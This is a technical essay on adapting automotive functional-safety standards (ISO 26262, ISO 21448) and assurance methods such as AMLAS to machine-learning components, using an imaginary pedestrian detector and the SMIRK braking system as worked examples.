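Rigorous development reduces risk best when developers can correct the mistakes they find. Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software achieves its specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failure on the test set is serious, at every ASIL. A detector that misses 1% of the 20,000 pedestrians in its test set has 200 such failures. Developers cannot correct them one by one, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. They can retrain the network, but this changes many weights at once and may introduce new errors.

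Retraining also weakens the link between process and product. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that networks that behave similarly can have very different internal structures. A team could follow the same process twice with equal care and still be unable to reuse much of the first network's safety assessment for the second.

Because random hardware failures can't be eliminated, ISO 26262 accepts a low rate of them and sets target values. It has no comparable number for software errors. The developers can measure the detector's miss rate and include it in the safety case, but no objective in Part 6 gives them a limit to compare it with.

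The measured rate is also only an estimate from a sample. Even with an accurate long-run rate, developers could not predict exactly how many errors a particular car will make over a given number of journeys. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for the higher ASILs. The rest of the system would then have to compensate, for example by using a second recogniser of a different type to reveal disagreements.

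### Failures without a fault

Suppose a detector misses a man in dark clothes at dusk, even though the camera works and the processor multiplies the weights correctly. Engineers disagree about what to call this. Salay and colleagues trace errors to faults in the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's layout. They think the existing failure analysis applies because the result, as with most software failures, is a wrong output for some input. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) also describe systematic faults in networks, which they say the recommended methods are poor at finding. Under ISO 21448, the same miss can count as a functional insufficiency.

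Whether the miss is called a fault or a limit on nominal performance affects which standard the claim belongs to. If it is a fault, developers can link a claim about finding people at dusk to ISO 26262, but they then face the difficulties with testing and error rates described above. If it is a limit on nominal performance, which ISO excludes from Part 6, ISO 26262 has no objective for it.

When Salay and Czarnecki examined the draft of ISO 21448 in 2018, it covered performance limits in the hazard analysis, safety concept and vehicle tests, but had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262 for developing the software. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) similarly found that the first published version had no strict criteria for problems such as inputs unlike the training data.

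Harm can also come from the way people react to a system that works. Drivers who trust an assistance function may stop watching the road and, with less practice, become worse at taking over. ISO 26262 covers some of this as foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues consider that too narrow, because a driver can lose skill without misusing anything, and recommend a broader definition of a hazard.

### Counting the methods that remain

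Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much the two main obstacles matter. They began with the 83 software methods in the 2011 edition. The earlier count of 75 probably left out the coding-guideline topics, since there are exactly eight of them. By their categories, 41 of the 83 are for verification or testing. The others are good design and coding practices, or ways to detect and handle errors at runtime.

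For verification and testing separately, they calculated the share of methods that remains usable when an obstacle is present. Their score for ASIL a is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable and 0 if it is not. R(m, a) is 2 if the method is highly recommended at that ASIL, 1 if it is recommended, and 0 if there is no recommendation. A method that the standard recommends more strongly therefore counts for more.

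Their appendix lists four methods for handling errors, which make a convenient example even though they belong to neither verification nor testing. At ASIL D, the weights are:

| Method | What it does | R at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | Returns to an earlier state or repeats an operation | 1 |
| Graceful degradation | Gives up less important functions first | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | Runs different software side by side | 2 |
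| Correcting codes for data | Repairs corrupted data | 1 |

Salay and Czarnecki consider all four applicable to machine learning, so the score is 6/6, or 1. If a team cannot build a second detector that is different enough from the first, parallel redundancy no longer counts, and the score falls to (1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. At ASIL C, where redundancy has a weight of only 1, the score without it is 4/5, or 0.80.

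Averaged over the four ASILs, the published scores are:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretability | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between ASILs. Without a specification, developers can still use about half of the methods of each type. Without interpretability, they lose roughly three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, because a tester can compare outputs with expected results without understanding how the software produced them.

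The pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and interpretability, a combination the table does not cover. A method that is unusable when one of these is missing is still unusable when both are, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These numbers measure only how applicable the methods are, so a method that finds most dangerous errors counts the same as one that finds none if the standard recommends them equally strongly. Code coverage is an example of how this can mislead. If the testing methods include the coverage metrics, as their place in the standard suggests, Salay and Czarnecki must have counted those metrics as applicable to get a score of 0.97. The values of C(m) are also their own judgements, and counting "highly recommended" as exactly twice "recommended" is a convention.

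### The 2018 edition and the next one

The scores are also for the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced. The foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists the main changes to the series. They include requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, and guidance on model-based development, software safety analysis and fault tolerance, but the list does not mention machine learning.

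Some changes do affect the count. The table of coding guidelines grew from eight topics to nine, and the clause on "software unit testing" became one on "software unit verification". Anyone who wants scores for the current edition would have to go through its tables again. The obstacles remain, because adding coding guidelines does not specify how a pedestrian appears in pixel data.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being developed. UL, a company that certifies products, predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it would adapt the use of Part 6 to machine learning and appear in 2027. Work on Part 6 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By July 2026, expected publication had moved to the second quarter of 2028, according to *Automotive standards update* (2026) from Omnex, a training company. Omnex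 still listed the validation of machine learning, including the quality of training data and changes in a network's performance over time, among the gaps that the committees needed to fill.

### Verification and interpretability by 2026

Formal verification has made the most definite progress. Given a test image x in which the network reports a pedestrian, a solver can try to prove that the network also reports one for every image x′ whose pixels all satisfy |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε, for some small ε. Many solvers do this by calculating bounds on the neurons' values and carrying them through the network to the output. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is active for all of these inputs. Early solvers could handle networks of a few hundred neurons, and current ones can prove properties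 of this kind for some networks with millions of weights.

Unlike a test, such a proof covers infinitely many images, and nobody has to read the weights. It gives developers good evidence that slight camera noise will not make the network stop detecting this person. It does not cover a different person, or the same person crouching, because those images differ from the original by much more than ε. To prove that the network finds all pedestrians, the developers would need a formal definition of a pedestrian, which they still lack.

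Interpretability research may provide some of the terms needed to state richer properties. Schwalbe and Schels wanted to verify rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". A solver can check this rule only if someone has found where the network represents heads. They tested the idea on a small network that recognised 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. To find out whether the network represented the digits on speed-limit signs, they trained a small extra layer to locate a digit from its internal values.

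For the digit 3, their best setup achieved a mean overlap of 0.47 between the predicted and actual locations (1 is a perfect match). Without preliminary training of the extra layer, it scored only 0.09. The network does seem to contain information about the digit, but a safety rule based on such an imprecise reading would be weak evidence. Road signs are also much more uniform than people. Researchers have since identified human concepts in far larger networks. This can help a reviewer find a problem such as reliance on zebra crossings, but it does not yet let them inspect everything the network does.

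The car industry does not regard these problems as solved. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a China Radio International report from September 2026, describes a new project for an international standard on AI safety in vehicles, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. The report names the poor interpretability and inherent uncertainty of large models as challenges for the whole industry. The project also aims to set a numerical failure limit, which ISO 26262 lacks for software. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit for automated driving of one failure in 10,000 hours of operation, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. A camera that takes 30 images a second records about a billion images in 10,000 hours, so a test set of 20,000 pedestrians could not show by itself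 that a detector meets its share of the limit.

Even if reviewers could read the detector as easily as ordinary code, much of ISO 26262 would still not apply. The detector would then belong in the first row of Salay and Czarnecki's table, which covers interpretable models without a complete specification. By their count, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply to such models, which is one reason they also propose replacement requirements for the clauses that do not fit.

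## Can ISO 26262 be adapted clause by clause?

The most conservative proposal keeps ISO 26262 and changes only the requirements that do not fit machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in Part 6. They left unchanged those that machine learning does not affect, reworded some of the others, and wrote new ones for steps the standard does not mention, such as collecting training data. They also kept the standard's reliance on rigorous development. Their numbering follows the withdrawn 2011 edition, and some requirements have since been renumbered. For example, the requirement on choosing a programming language was 5.4.6 and is now 5.4.2.

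### Whether to use machine learning at all

The first proposed addition is a decision gate. Before development starts, the team must assess whether a safety requirement needs machine learning, and must write an ordinary program if that would do the job acceptably. The decision depends on whether the requirement can be specified completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be, but "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, because radar or laser sensors with conventional signal processing can do it.

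A team can sometimes replace a requirement to detect pedestrians with one to detect obstacles, since a system that finds every obstacle also finds every pedestrian. This is enough for a car that only has to avoid people, but not for one that must choose which of two obstacles to hit. Salay and Czarnecki allow the replacement only if the more cautious function is still acceptable. For emergency braking it may not be, because the car would also brake for obstacles such as cardboard boxes. That makes it harder to meet the other safety goal, which is not to brake needlessly with a lorry close behind.

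### Specifying what can be specified

If the team does need machine learning, the adapted requirement 6.4.1 replaces the complete specification with two documents. One contains requirements for the data. The other is the strongest partial specification the team can write, meaning a constraint that every input and output must satisfy even though it leaves some outputs open. For a function F, it has the form

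for every input I: if I satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together satisfy the postcondition.

Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds of constraint:

- A necessary condition, such as "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall", lets the software rule out anything taller.
- An invariant is a change g to the image that should not affect the answer, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). Adding snow is one example.
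- A constraint from context might exclude figures in shop windows, which may be mannequins.
- A probabilistic constraint, such as the known distribution of people's heights, cannot show that a single output is wrong, but it can reveal a dataset with too few children.

Developers can use a partial specification to generate training images, penalise violations during training, check the finished model, and monitor it on the road.

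Such a constraint is easy to get slightly wrong, though. One of Salay and Czarnecki's invariants requires the answer to stay the same when the contents of the image move one pixel to the right. Applied 2,000 times, it requires the same answer even after the pedestrian has moved out of the image. The invariant needs a precondition that the person stays in view. Testers can check this precondition on labelled images, but a monitor in the car can't because it has no labels.

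The data requirements must ensure that the dataset covers the possible inputs, with more examples where the risk is higher. Developers can divide the inputs into categories and sample from the combinations. For example, three kinds of weather, four postures and three distances give 36 combinations, and months of ordinary driving may not produce one image of somebody crouching in the snow. The team must also meet new requirements to collect the data, check them against the data requirements, and quantify the remaining uncertainty.

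Three of the adapted requirements could support these claims about the detector:

| Requirement (2011 edition) | Original | Adaptation | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1 | Software safety requirements address every function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement | They do so through a partial specification and data requirements | The two documents together address every detector failure that could violate a technical safety requirement |
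| 6.4.8 | Developers verify these requirements against the technical requirements, the system design and the hardware interface | Developers also verify that the requirements adequately cover the input domain | The requirements adequately cover what the camera can record within the ODD |
| 9.4.5 | Developers measure requirements coverage and structural coverage, and add tests or give a rationale if structural coverage is too low | Any added tests must also meet the data requirements | The test cases are complete and show no unintended functionality |

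The third adaptation is too weak to support its claim, because a team could fully comply with it by submitting the 100% code coverage it got from one photograph. Salay and Czarnecki suggest other coverage metrics for neural networks in their commentary, but the adapted text still refers to the standard's table of statement, branch and MC/DC coverage.

### Training and verifying the model

Salay and Czarnecki also require an analysis of the training procedure. It has to consider differences between training and operation, such as a camera mounted at another angle, and gradual changes in the world, such as new buildings. It must also cover the measures against overfitting and the way the loss function represents safety. For the last of these, a team could multiply the loss for each image by a factor c_i, so that training minimises

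(1/n) Σ c_i L(f_w(x_i), y_i),

with a larger c_i for a person directly in front of the car. The analysis can support a claim that training gave priority to dangerous errors. Whether the resulting network makes few of them is a matter for testing.

After training, developers verify the model against the partial specification, by formal proof if they can. Walk-throughs and inspections remain on the list of methods, so Salay and Czarnecki require developers to use the most interpretable type of model that can perform the task and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case.

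Salay and Czarnecki also want developers to find out why each test passed or failed. A network that relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing, for example, passes for the wrong reason. Evidence about reasons would make the test results much more convincing, but obtaining it for a large network is still a research problem. They acknowledge that many of their requirements depend on unfinished research, so a team may face a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet in full.

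### Designing around the errors

If rigorous development cannot make the model good enough, the rest of the system has to compensate. Salay and Czarnecki describe several reusable designs for this, called fault-tolerance patterns. In one of them, the safety envelope, a programmed component carries out the safety function, and the network only improves behaviour within the limits that component sets. The safety argument then does not need an error rate for the network, but the design works only if someone can specify the safety function completely.

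Another pattern is to fall back on a simple rule when the network's confidence is low. In their example, an automated car treats any uncertain object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian and drives more cautiously around it. This delays the car somewhat, but in an emergency braking system the same rule could cause a rear-end collision.

A third pattern combines several models, and its value depends on how different their errors are. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and the car accepts a detection from either. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 2 of the 20,000 pedestrians in the test set, compared with 200 for one detector. If the second detector misses 30% of the people the first one misses, they will both miss 60. Salay and Czarnecki note that developers can vary both the model type and the training data, but their own example trains different types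 of model on the same data. Accepting either detection also increases the number of false alarms.

### Other ways to adapt the standard

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, started from the unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. Seven of these need adaptation, according to the analysis by Salay and colleagues. Two experts in functional safety commented on the seven in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. The researchers drew three suggestions from what the experts had in common:

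- Requirements should apply to the training phase and the design of the network, instead of requiring people to understand its connections.
- Developers should measure the model's sensitivity, because a slight change to the input should not cause a large jump in the output.
- Test cases need more careful design, including methods to detect when the model is uncertain or outside its training domain.

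The sensitivity test has much in common with Salay and Czarnecki's invariants. The two proposals differ on training, because Salay and Czarnecki still want evidence about how the finished model reaches its answers. They have the better case, since the same training procedure can produce networks that behave differently. The experts considered existing tools sufficient for branch coverage and MC/DC, but Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage irrelevant for a neural network. These positions are compatible if the metric is easy to satisfy but uninformative. Two interviews are weak evidence for changing a standard, and the researchers present the study as a first step.

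*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) leaves the requirements unchanged and assigns each machine-learning activity to an existing work product, so an assessor would know which document to open for each piece of evidence. For example, the data specification and labelling rules go into the software safety requirements specification, and plans for spotting an outdated model go into the field observation instructions. The paper also uses ISO/PAS 21448, the first version of ISO 21448, to cover harm that occurs without a malfunction.

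They start with the vehicle-level concept in Part 3, and criticise the other proposals for addressing machine learning only at the software level. They argue that a design with two different networks may need two powerful processors, and that hardware chosen before software development begins may be unable to run both.

Radlak and colleagues illustrate their scheme with invented entries for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway in daylight. In one entry, the development team's report on dependent failures shows that the second set of lane markings, supposedly drawn independently, is just the first set shifted by a constant distance. This finding defeats a claim that two annotators had checked the labels independently, and it has an obvious place in the existing documents. Radlak and colleagues call the scheme preliminary because a full trial would require a team to develop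 a system and its dataset together and test them on the road.

### Replacing a listed method

Developers can replace an unsuitable method under the current edition of ISO 26262. Where a table in Part 6 offers alternatives, they can justify a combination that includes unlisted methods. In other tables, the entries are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and every method recommended at the relevant ASIL applies, but developers may still substitute an unlisted method if they give a rationale for why it complies with the corresponding requirement. In both cases, the rationale must address the requirement, not just the new method's resemblance to the old one.

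The rationale is in effect an argument for the assurance-case claim that the chosen methods are enough to meet the requirement. For example, a team that replaces MC/DC with neuron coverage has to argue that high neuron coverage indicates complete test cases for its network. Suitable evidence would be an experiment in which test sets with higher coverage found more of the pedestrians that the network misses.

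However, the claim is part of a conformance argument and can be true of a detector that is too unreliable to use. The rule also favours the listed methods in practice, because ISO accepts a rationale based on them as sufficient, although it denies any bias against other methods. A team that reports meaningless code coverage may therefore have to justify less than a team that tries a better, unlisted method.

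The rule also does not extend to whole requirements. The 2011 text of 9.4.5 requires structural coverage, so a team that measured only coverage of weather and posture would need a reviewed rationale for not complying. Nor can the rule add requirements that are missing. Part 6 does not require label checking, so a team could train on badly labelled images without violating any of its requirements. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki's new requirements for data and training are more valuable than their rewording of the old ones.

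### How much performance is enough?

Two teams could follow every adapted requirement, yet one team's detector could miss 200 of the 20,000 pedestrians and the other's 1,000. An assessor could not determine from the adapted clauses whether to accept both, one or neither. Salay and Czarnecki write that the safety requirements and their ASIL determine the maximum acceptable error rate, but they give no way to calculate it. Radlak and colleagues put pass/fail criteria outside their scope. Their example limits the error in lane position to "the defined threshold", and they call the percentages in their label-checking examples arbitrary.

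A trained network usually goes into service with failures its developers know about, so somebody has to decide how many are tolerable. Defenders of the clause-by-clause approach could correctly answer that ISO 26262 sets no error rate for conventional software either, but this is not very persuasive when the failures are already known.

They could also answer, more convincingly, that no standard for all cars could contain the right number. The same miss rate may be tolerable in a car whose radar can also trigger the brakes but far too high in one that relies on the camera alone. A clause can still require developers to set a limit before testing, derive it from the safety goal and defend it in the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. But this answer implies that the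 adapted clauses are not enough by themselves, because the decisive reasoning is about one particular car.

### The third edition

The 2018 edition of Part 6, which ISO confirmed in 2024, is still current. The third edition is now a Draft International Standard, which national standards bodies vote on. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on Part 5, which covers hardware, on 14 October 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. The British standards body BSI's committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, shows Parts 7, 8 and 9 open for public comment from the same date. Standards Norway also lists ISO's draft of Part 6.

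The publication date is uncertain. Omnex forecast publication in the second quarter of 2028, assuming a draft in the last quarter of 2027. The ballot opened about a year ahead of that timetable, so publication may come earlier too. By July 2026, Part 6 had received about 300 comments, more than any other part.

It is also unclear how far the new Part 6 will cover machine learning. UL predicted in 2024 that the revision would extend the annex on software configuration to machine learning, but the preparatory work was just starting then. The scope of the draft Part 5 still excludes nominal performance. If Part 6 keeps the same exclusion, it will still not cover a detector that misses someone while everything works as designed, however well the committee adapts the other clauses. The committee may also put its AI requirements in a separate standard, since BSI lists a proposed two-part standard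 on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO 8800.

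## What do argument patterns for machine learning add?

If developers adapt ISO 26262 clause by clause, the standard still determines the structure of their argument. They can instead argue about the learned component first, then link the standard's objectives to the claims in that argument. Argument patterns help with this second approach. A pattern is a reusable piece of an assurance case with placeholders in curly brackets, such as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". Engineers replace the placeholder with, for example, "the pedestrian detector" and add the evidence.

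The objectives in ISO 26262 normally guide developers as they build a safety case, but none of them concerns a trained model. *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) fills this gap with a pattern for arguing a single claim, that an ML component correctly implements its safety requirements. The pattern is part of a broader method for generating automotive safety cases, so the claim about the component supports claims about the whole car. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the pattern covers data quality, model training and monitoring in operation.

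Wozniak and colleagues apply the pattern to a system that avoids pedestrians, which shows that engineers can use it for a realistic function. In a similar safety case for the imaginary detector, the chain from safety goal to software requirement would stay the same. The pattern would begin at the requirement to recognise a pedestrian, which developers cannot refine any further. As with DO-178C, the function's safety also depends on whether the requirements are right.

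### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, combines argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and Hawkins, 2020) presented an early set of patterns. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) developed them into a six-stage method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled data and finish learning before deployment.

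| Stage | Objective | Main artefacts | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Establish what the component must do for the system to be safe | Descriptions of the system, component and environment; safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into requirements for a model | ML safety requirements; validation results | The translation is valid, and the model satisfies the ML requirements |
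| 3. Data | Specify, obtain and check the data | Data requirements with a justification; three datasets; generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | Development log; model; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on inputs that played no part in development | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each ML requirement |
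| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model into the system | Log of assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results | The system safety requirements still hold after integration |

At the end of each stage, developers fill in its pattern, and the six completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

Stage 1 rests on the assumption that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. Evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose hazard analysis proved incomplete once clinicians were using the system. It could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen.

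In Stage 2, developers write requirements for the model's performance and for its robustness, meaning how well it performs when conditions vary. They validate these requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them.

Stage 3 involves four claims about the data. The data must be relevant to the system and its surroundings, which is doubtful if the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain. They must be complete, covering the conditions in the robustness requirements, and balanced, with enough examples of each class. They must also be accurate, especially in their labels. The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, including rain, fog and glare, with three or four values each. That makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

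Developers use the internal test data to choose between candidate models in Stage 4, so a good score on those data partly reflects the choice. Stage 5 therefore needs verification data that the development team has not seen. These data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden person in low light, and do not have to be balanced. The Stage 5 pattern also has separate claims that verification was independent, that the test platform represents the real one, and that the data are sufficient for the intent of the requirement, so an assessor can accept the test score and still reject one of these claims.

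The model may behave differently after integration. The car's computer may store the weights less precisely than the computer that trained the model, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. They also need monitoring to detect when the assumptions behind the safety case stop holding.

The 2021 version of AMLAS labels 34 artefacts, from A to HH, and the 2025 version has 36. Some letters in Stage 6 now refer to different artefacts. DD, for example, was a log of erroneous behaviour and is now a log of deployment assumptions, so a traceability link that gives only the letter may lead to the wrong document.

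### From a braking requirement to a fog test

The chain below applies AMLAS to the imaginary pedestrian detector, using figures that Paterson and colleagues chose to illustrate a detector of stop signs:

- System requirement: the car brakes in time for a person in its path.
- Component requirement (Stage 1): the detector finds any person in the car's path, in the correct position, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres.
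- ML requirements (Stage 2): the detector's mean average precision is at least 0.90, and it stays there throughout the specified ranges of rain, fog and glare.
- Data requirement (Stage 3): the images cover every feasible combination of these conditions.
- Verification result (Stage 5): when engineers add artificial fog to the verification images, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5.

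This result supports the robustness requirement only if the ODD contains no denser fog. Checking this requires converting the fog level of 0.5 to metres of visibility.

Mean average precision is a common score for object detectors. A detection counts as correct if the box that the model draws overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. When developers lower the confidence needed to report a person, recall (the share of people found) rises, and precision (the share of reports that are correct) usually falls. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, the average precision for one class is

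AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

and the mean is over all classes, of which this detector has only one.

The link between the component requirement and this score is the weakest. Suppose a detector never gives a false alarm but finds a person in only 90% of the images, however low its threshold. Then p(r) is 1 up to r = 0.9 and 0 beyond it, so the average precision is exactly 0.90. The detector meets the ML requirement but not the component requirement of 95%.

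Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must justify the threshold, but they describe part of the justification backwards. They propose to show that any box too inaccurate for the score also violates the limit on position error. The safety argument requires showing that any box accurate enough for the score also respects the limit, which may not be true. If boxes pass with an overlap of 0.5 (the shared area divided by the combined area), a box half as tall as the person can pass. A car that judged distance from the height of the box would then place the person twice as far away as they really are.

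The 95% detection rate must also suit the tracking software, which waits for five successive detections. If misses were independent, the detector would find a person in all of the first five images only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and otherwise the car would brake later. Stage 1 requires a description of the system's architecture, so the developers have the information to notice this problem.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a small system

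The most detailed published application of AMLAS is to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

A radar looks for objects less than four seconds from a collision. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image is too unlike the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. The ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case needed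 all 34 artefacts even with these restrictions.

The SMIRK team used ISO 21448 for the system and AMLAS for the ML component. Under ISO 21448, they specified the system, analysed its risks, tested it and modified the design when they found limitations. This produced the system requirement that AMLAS starts from: SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop then identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, someone may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

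Most of the numbers in the resulting requirements came from earlier work:

| Requirement for pedestrian recognition | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians when a collision is less than 4 seconds away | An existing system design, checked against braking distances |
| 93% accuracy within 80 metres | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres | Earlier research |
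| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Earlier research |
| At most one miss per five images, in 99% of five-image sequences | A case study of pedestrian crossings |
| Position correct to within 50 centimetres | The same case study |

The four-second limit has the best support. A car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range in the other requirements. The 93% figure has much less support, because Hawkins and colleagues include examples in AMLAS only for clarification. Borg and colleagues validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Such tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93% and brakes properly in the simulator, but the stated rationale for the figure is not based on an acceptable risk of injury.

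The numbers are also poorly matched. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians and its misses were independent, about 96% of five-image sequences would contain at most one miss. To reach the required 99%, the detector could miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians.

The ML requirements do not fully capture the system requirement. For the "only if" half, the main ML requirement is to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A life-size picture of a person resembles the training data, so this requirement does not cover it. The limit on false positives per image would help only if the test images included such pictures.

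Borg and colleagues made a matrix that marks related ML and data requirements with crosses but doesn't include the reasons they are related. It also has no column for one of the 20 data requirements, which is to include both positive and negative examples. The team added this requirement mainly to match earlier work and pre-empt questions from assessors; the images already contain plenty of background without pedestrians. The formal inspections were more productive. Reviewers noticed that the specification lacked requirements to recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance.

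The evidence for those two requirements is thin. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians by varying speed, direction and distance, but the simulator offered only eight human figures. They used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker). Using different figures for verification was sensible because it tests whether the detector recognises people it has never seen. But if a detector failed on one in five kinds of pedestrian, a test with three randomly chosen figures would miss the failure about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), however many scenarios it included.

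This problem is hard to see because the team took the ODD's pedestrian population from the simulator's catalogue. The claim that the data cover all types of pedestrian in the ODD is therefore true almost by definition, even though every child in the catalogue is a boy and every road worker is a man.

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown sufficient evidence for the ML component in SMIRK. They also report three difficulties:

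- Synthetic images make poor negative examples. SMIRK's were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which are easier to tell from people than a statue or a coat on a fence.
- The evaluation of object detectors is unintuitive, and the team needed training in it. For example, an ordinary false-positive rate needs a count of correct rejections, but an image contains no definite number of places where a detector correctly reports nothing. The team had to count false positives per image instead.
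- The formula for choosing the best model decides how to trade missed pedestrians against needless braking, so everyone on the project has to agree on it.

The last of these is a safety decision, but it can easily look like a technical detail of training.

### Matching AMLAS with another set of objectives

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), which also maintains GSN, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The document lists 44 objectives at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the complete platform, such as a car. One appendix compares them with the 2021 version of AMLAS.

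AMLAS has 18 objectives across its six stages. The club leaves six of these, one per stage, out of its comparison with SCSC-153B because they are about creating the assurance argument, and SCSC-153B does not prescribe the argument's form. It finds related objectives in SCSC-153B for the other twelve and concludes that SCSC-153B suitably covers the topics in AMLAS. The match is clearest for data management. For example, the AMLAS objective of checking whether the data meet their requirements corresponds to the club's objective that the data capture the required behaviour.

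The club's "top-level" comparison is coarse. It treats the AMLAS stages for learning and verification largely as one, which hides a difference over verification data. In AMLAS, the model must not have encountered this data during development, but the club's definition allows it to overlap with the data the developers used. A team could therefore satisfy the matching objective in SCSC-153B with data that would invalidate the AMLAS claim.

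The comparison names 21 of the club's 44 objectives. The other 23 include all those about people, such as suitable training for users, and all those about interacting systems and about changes to the computation during use. They also include explainability and support for investigating accidents. AMLAS may still cover the subject of a missing objective, because the club looked for matches in only one direction and often gave just a few examples. For instance, the list omits the objective of tolerating inputs unlike the training data, although AMLAS requires developers to monitor for them. The missing objectives about people are more informative, because AMLAS covers only the ML component. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without other standards.

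### New patterns for new kinds of model

AMLAS starts with a component that has a defined task. The task of a vision-language-action model is harder to define, because the model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces both driving actions and explanations. A passenger could tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one pattern for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

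Analysts fill in the patterns using an extended version of the usual hazard analysis, which covers nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they consider what a dangerous instruction could cause and also record what should happen after a safe one. Both patterns are needed because a car could satisfy the first by rejecting every instruction.

Yu and colleagues apply the method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The new patterns identify a hazard that does not arise with a pedestrian detector, but they are less developed than AMLAS. Whether "overtake" is dangerous depends on the traffic, so someone has to label each instruction in context before a test can measure anything. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, but those points are used to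 score driving models and are not a safety target. The published procedure also attaches "suitable" evidence to every lowest-level claim but has no step for when none exists. Yu and colleagues leave support for traceability to future work.

Lee and colleagues address a wider range of AI systems, including those whose developers discover new capabilities after training. Their four patterns cover evaluation that uncovers such capabilities, comparison with an existing system when no correct answers are available, frequent model updates, and accepting risk below a threshold. Their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders.

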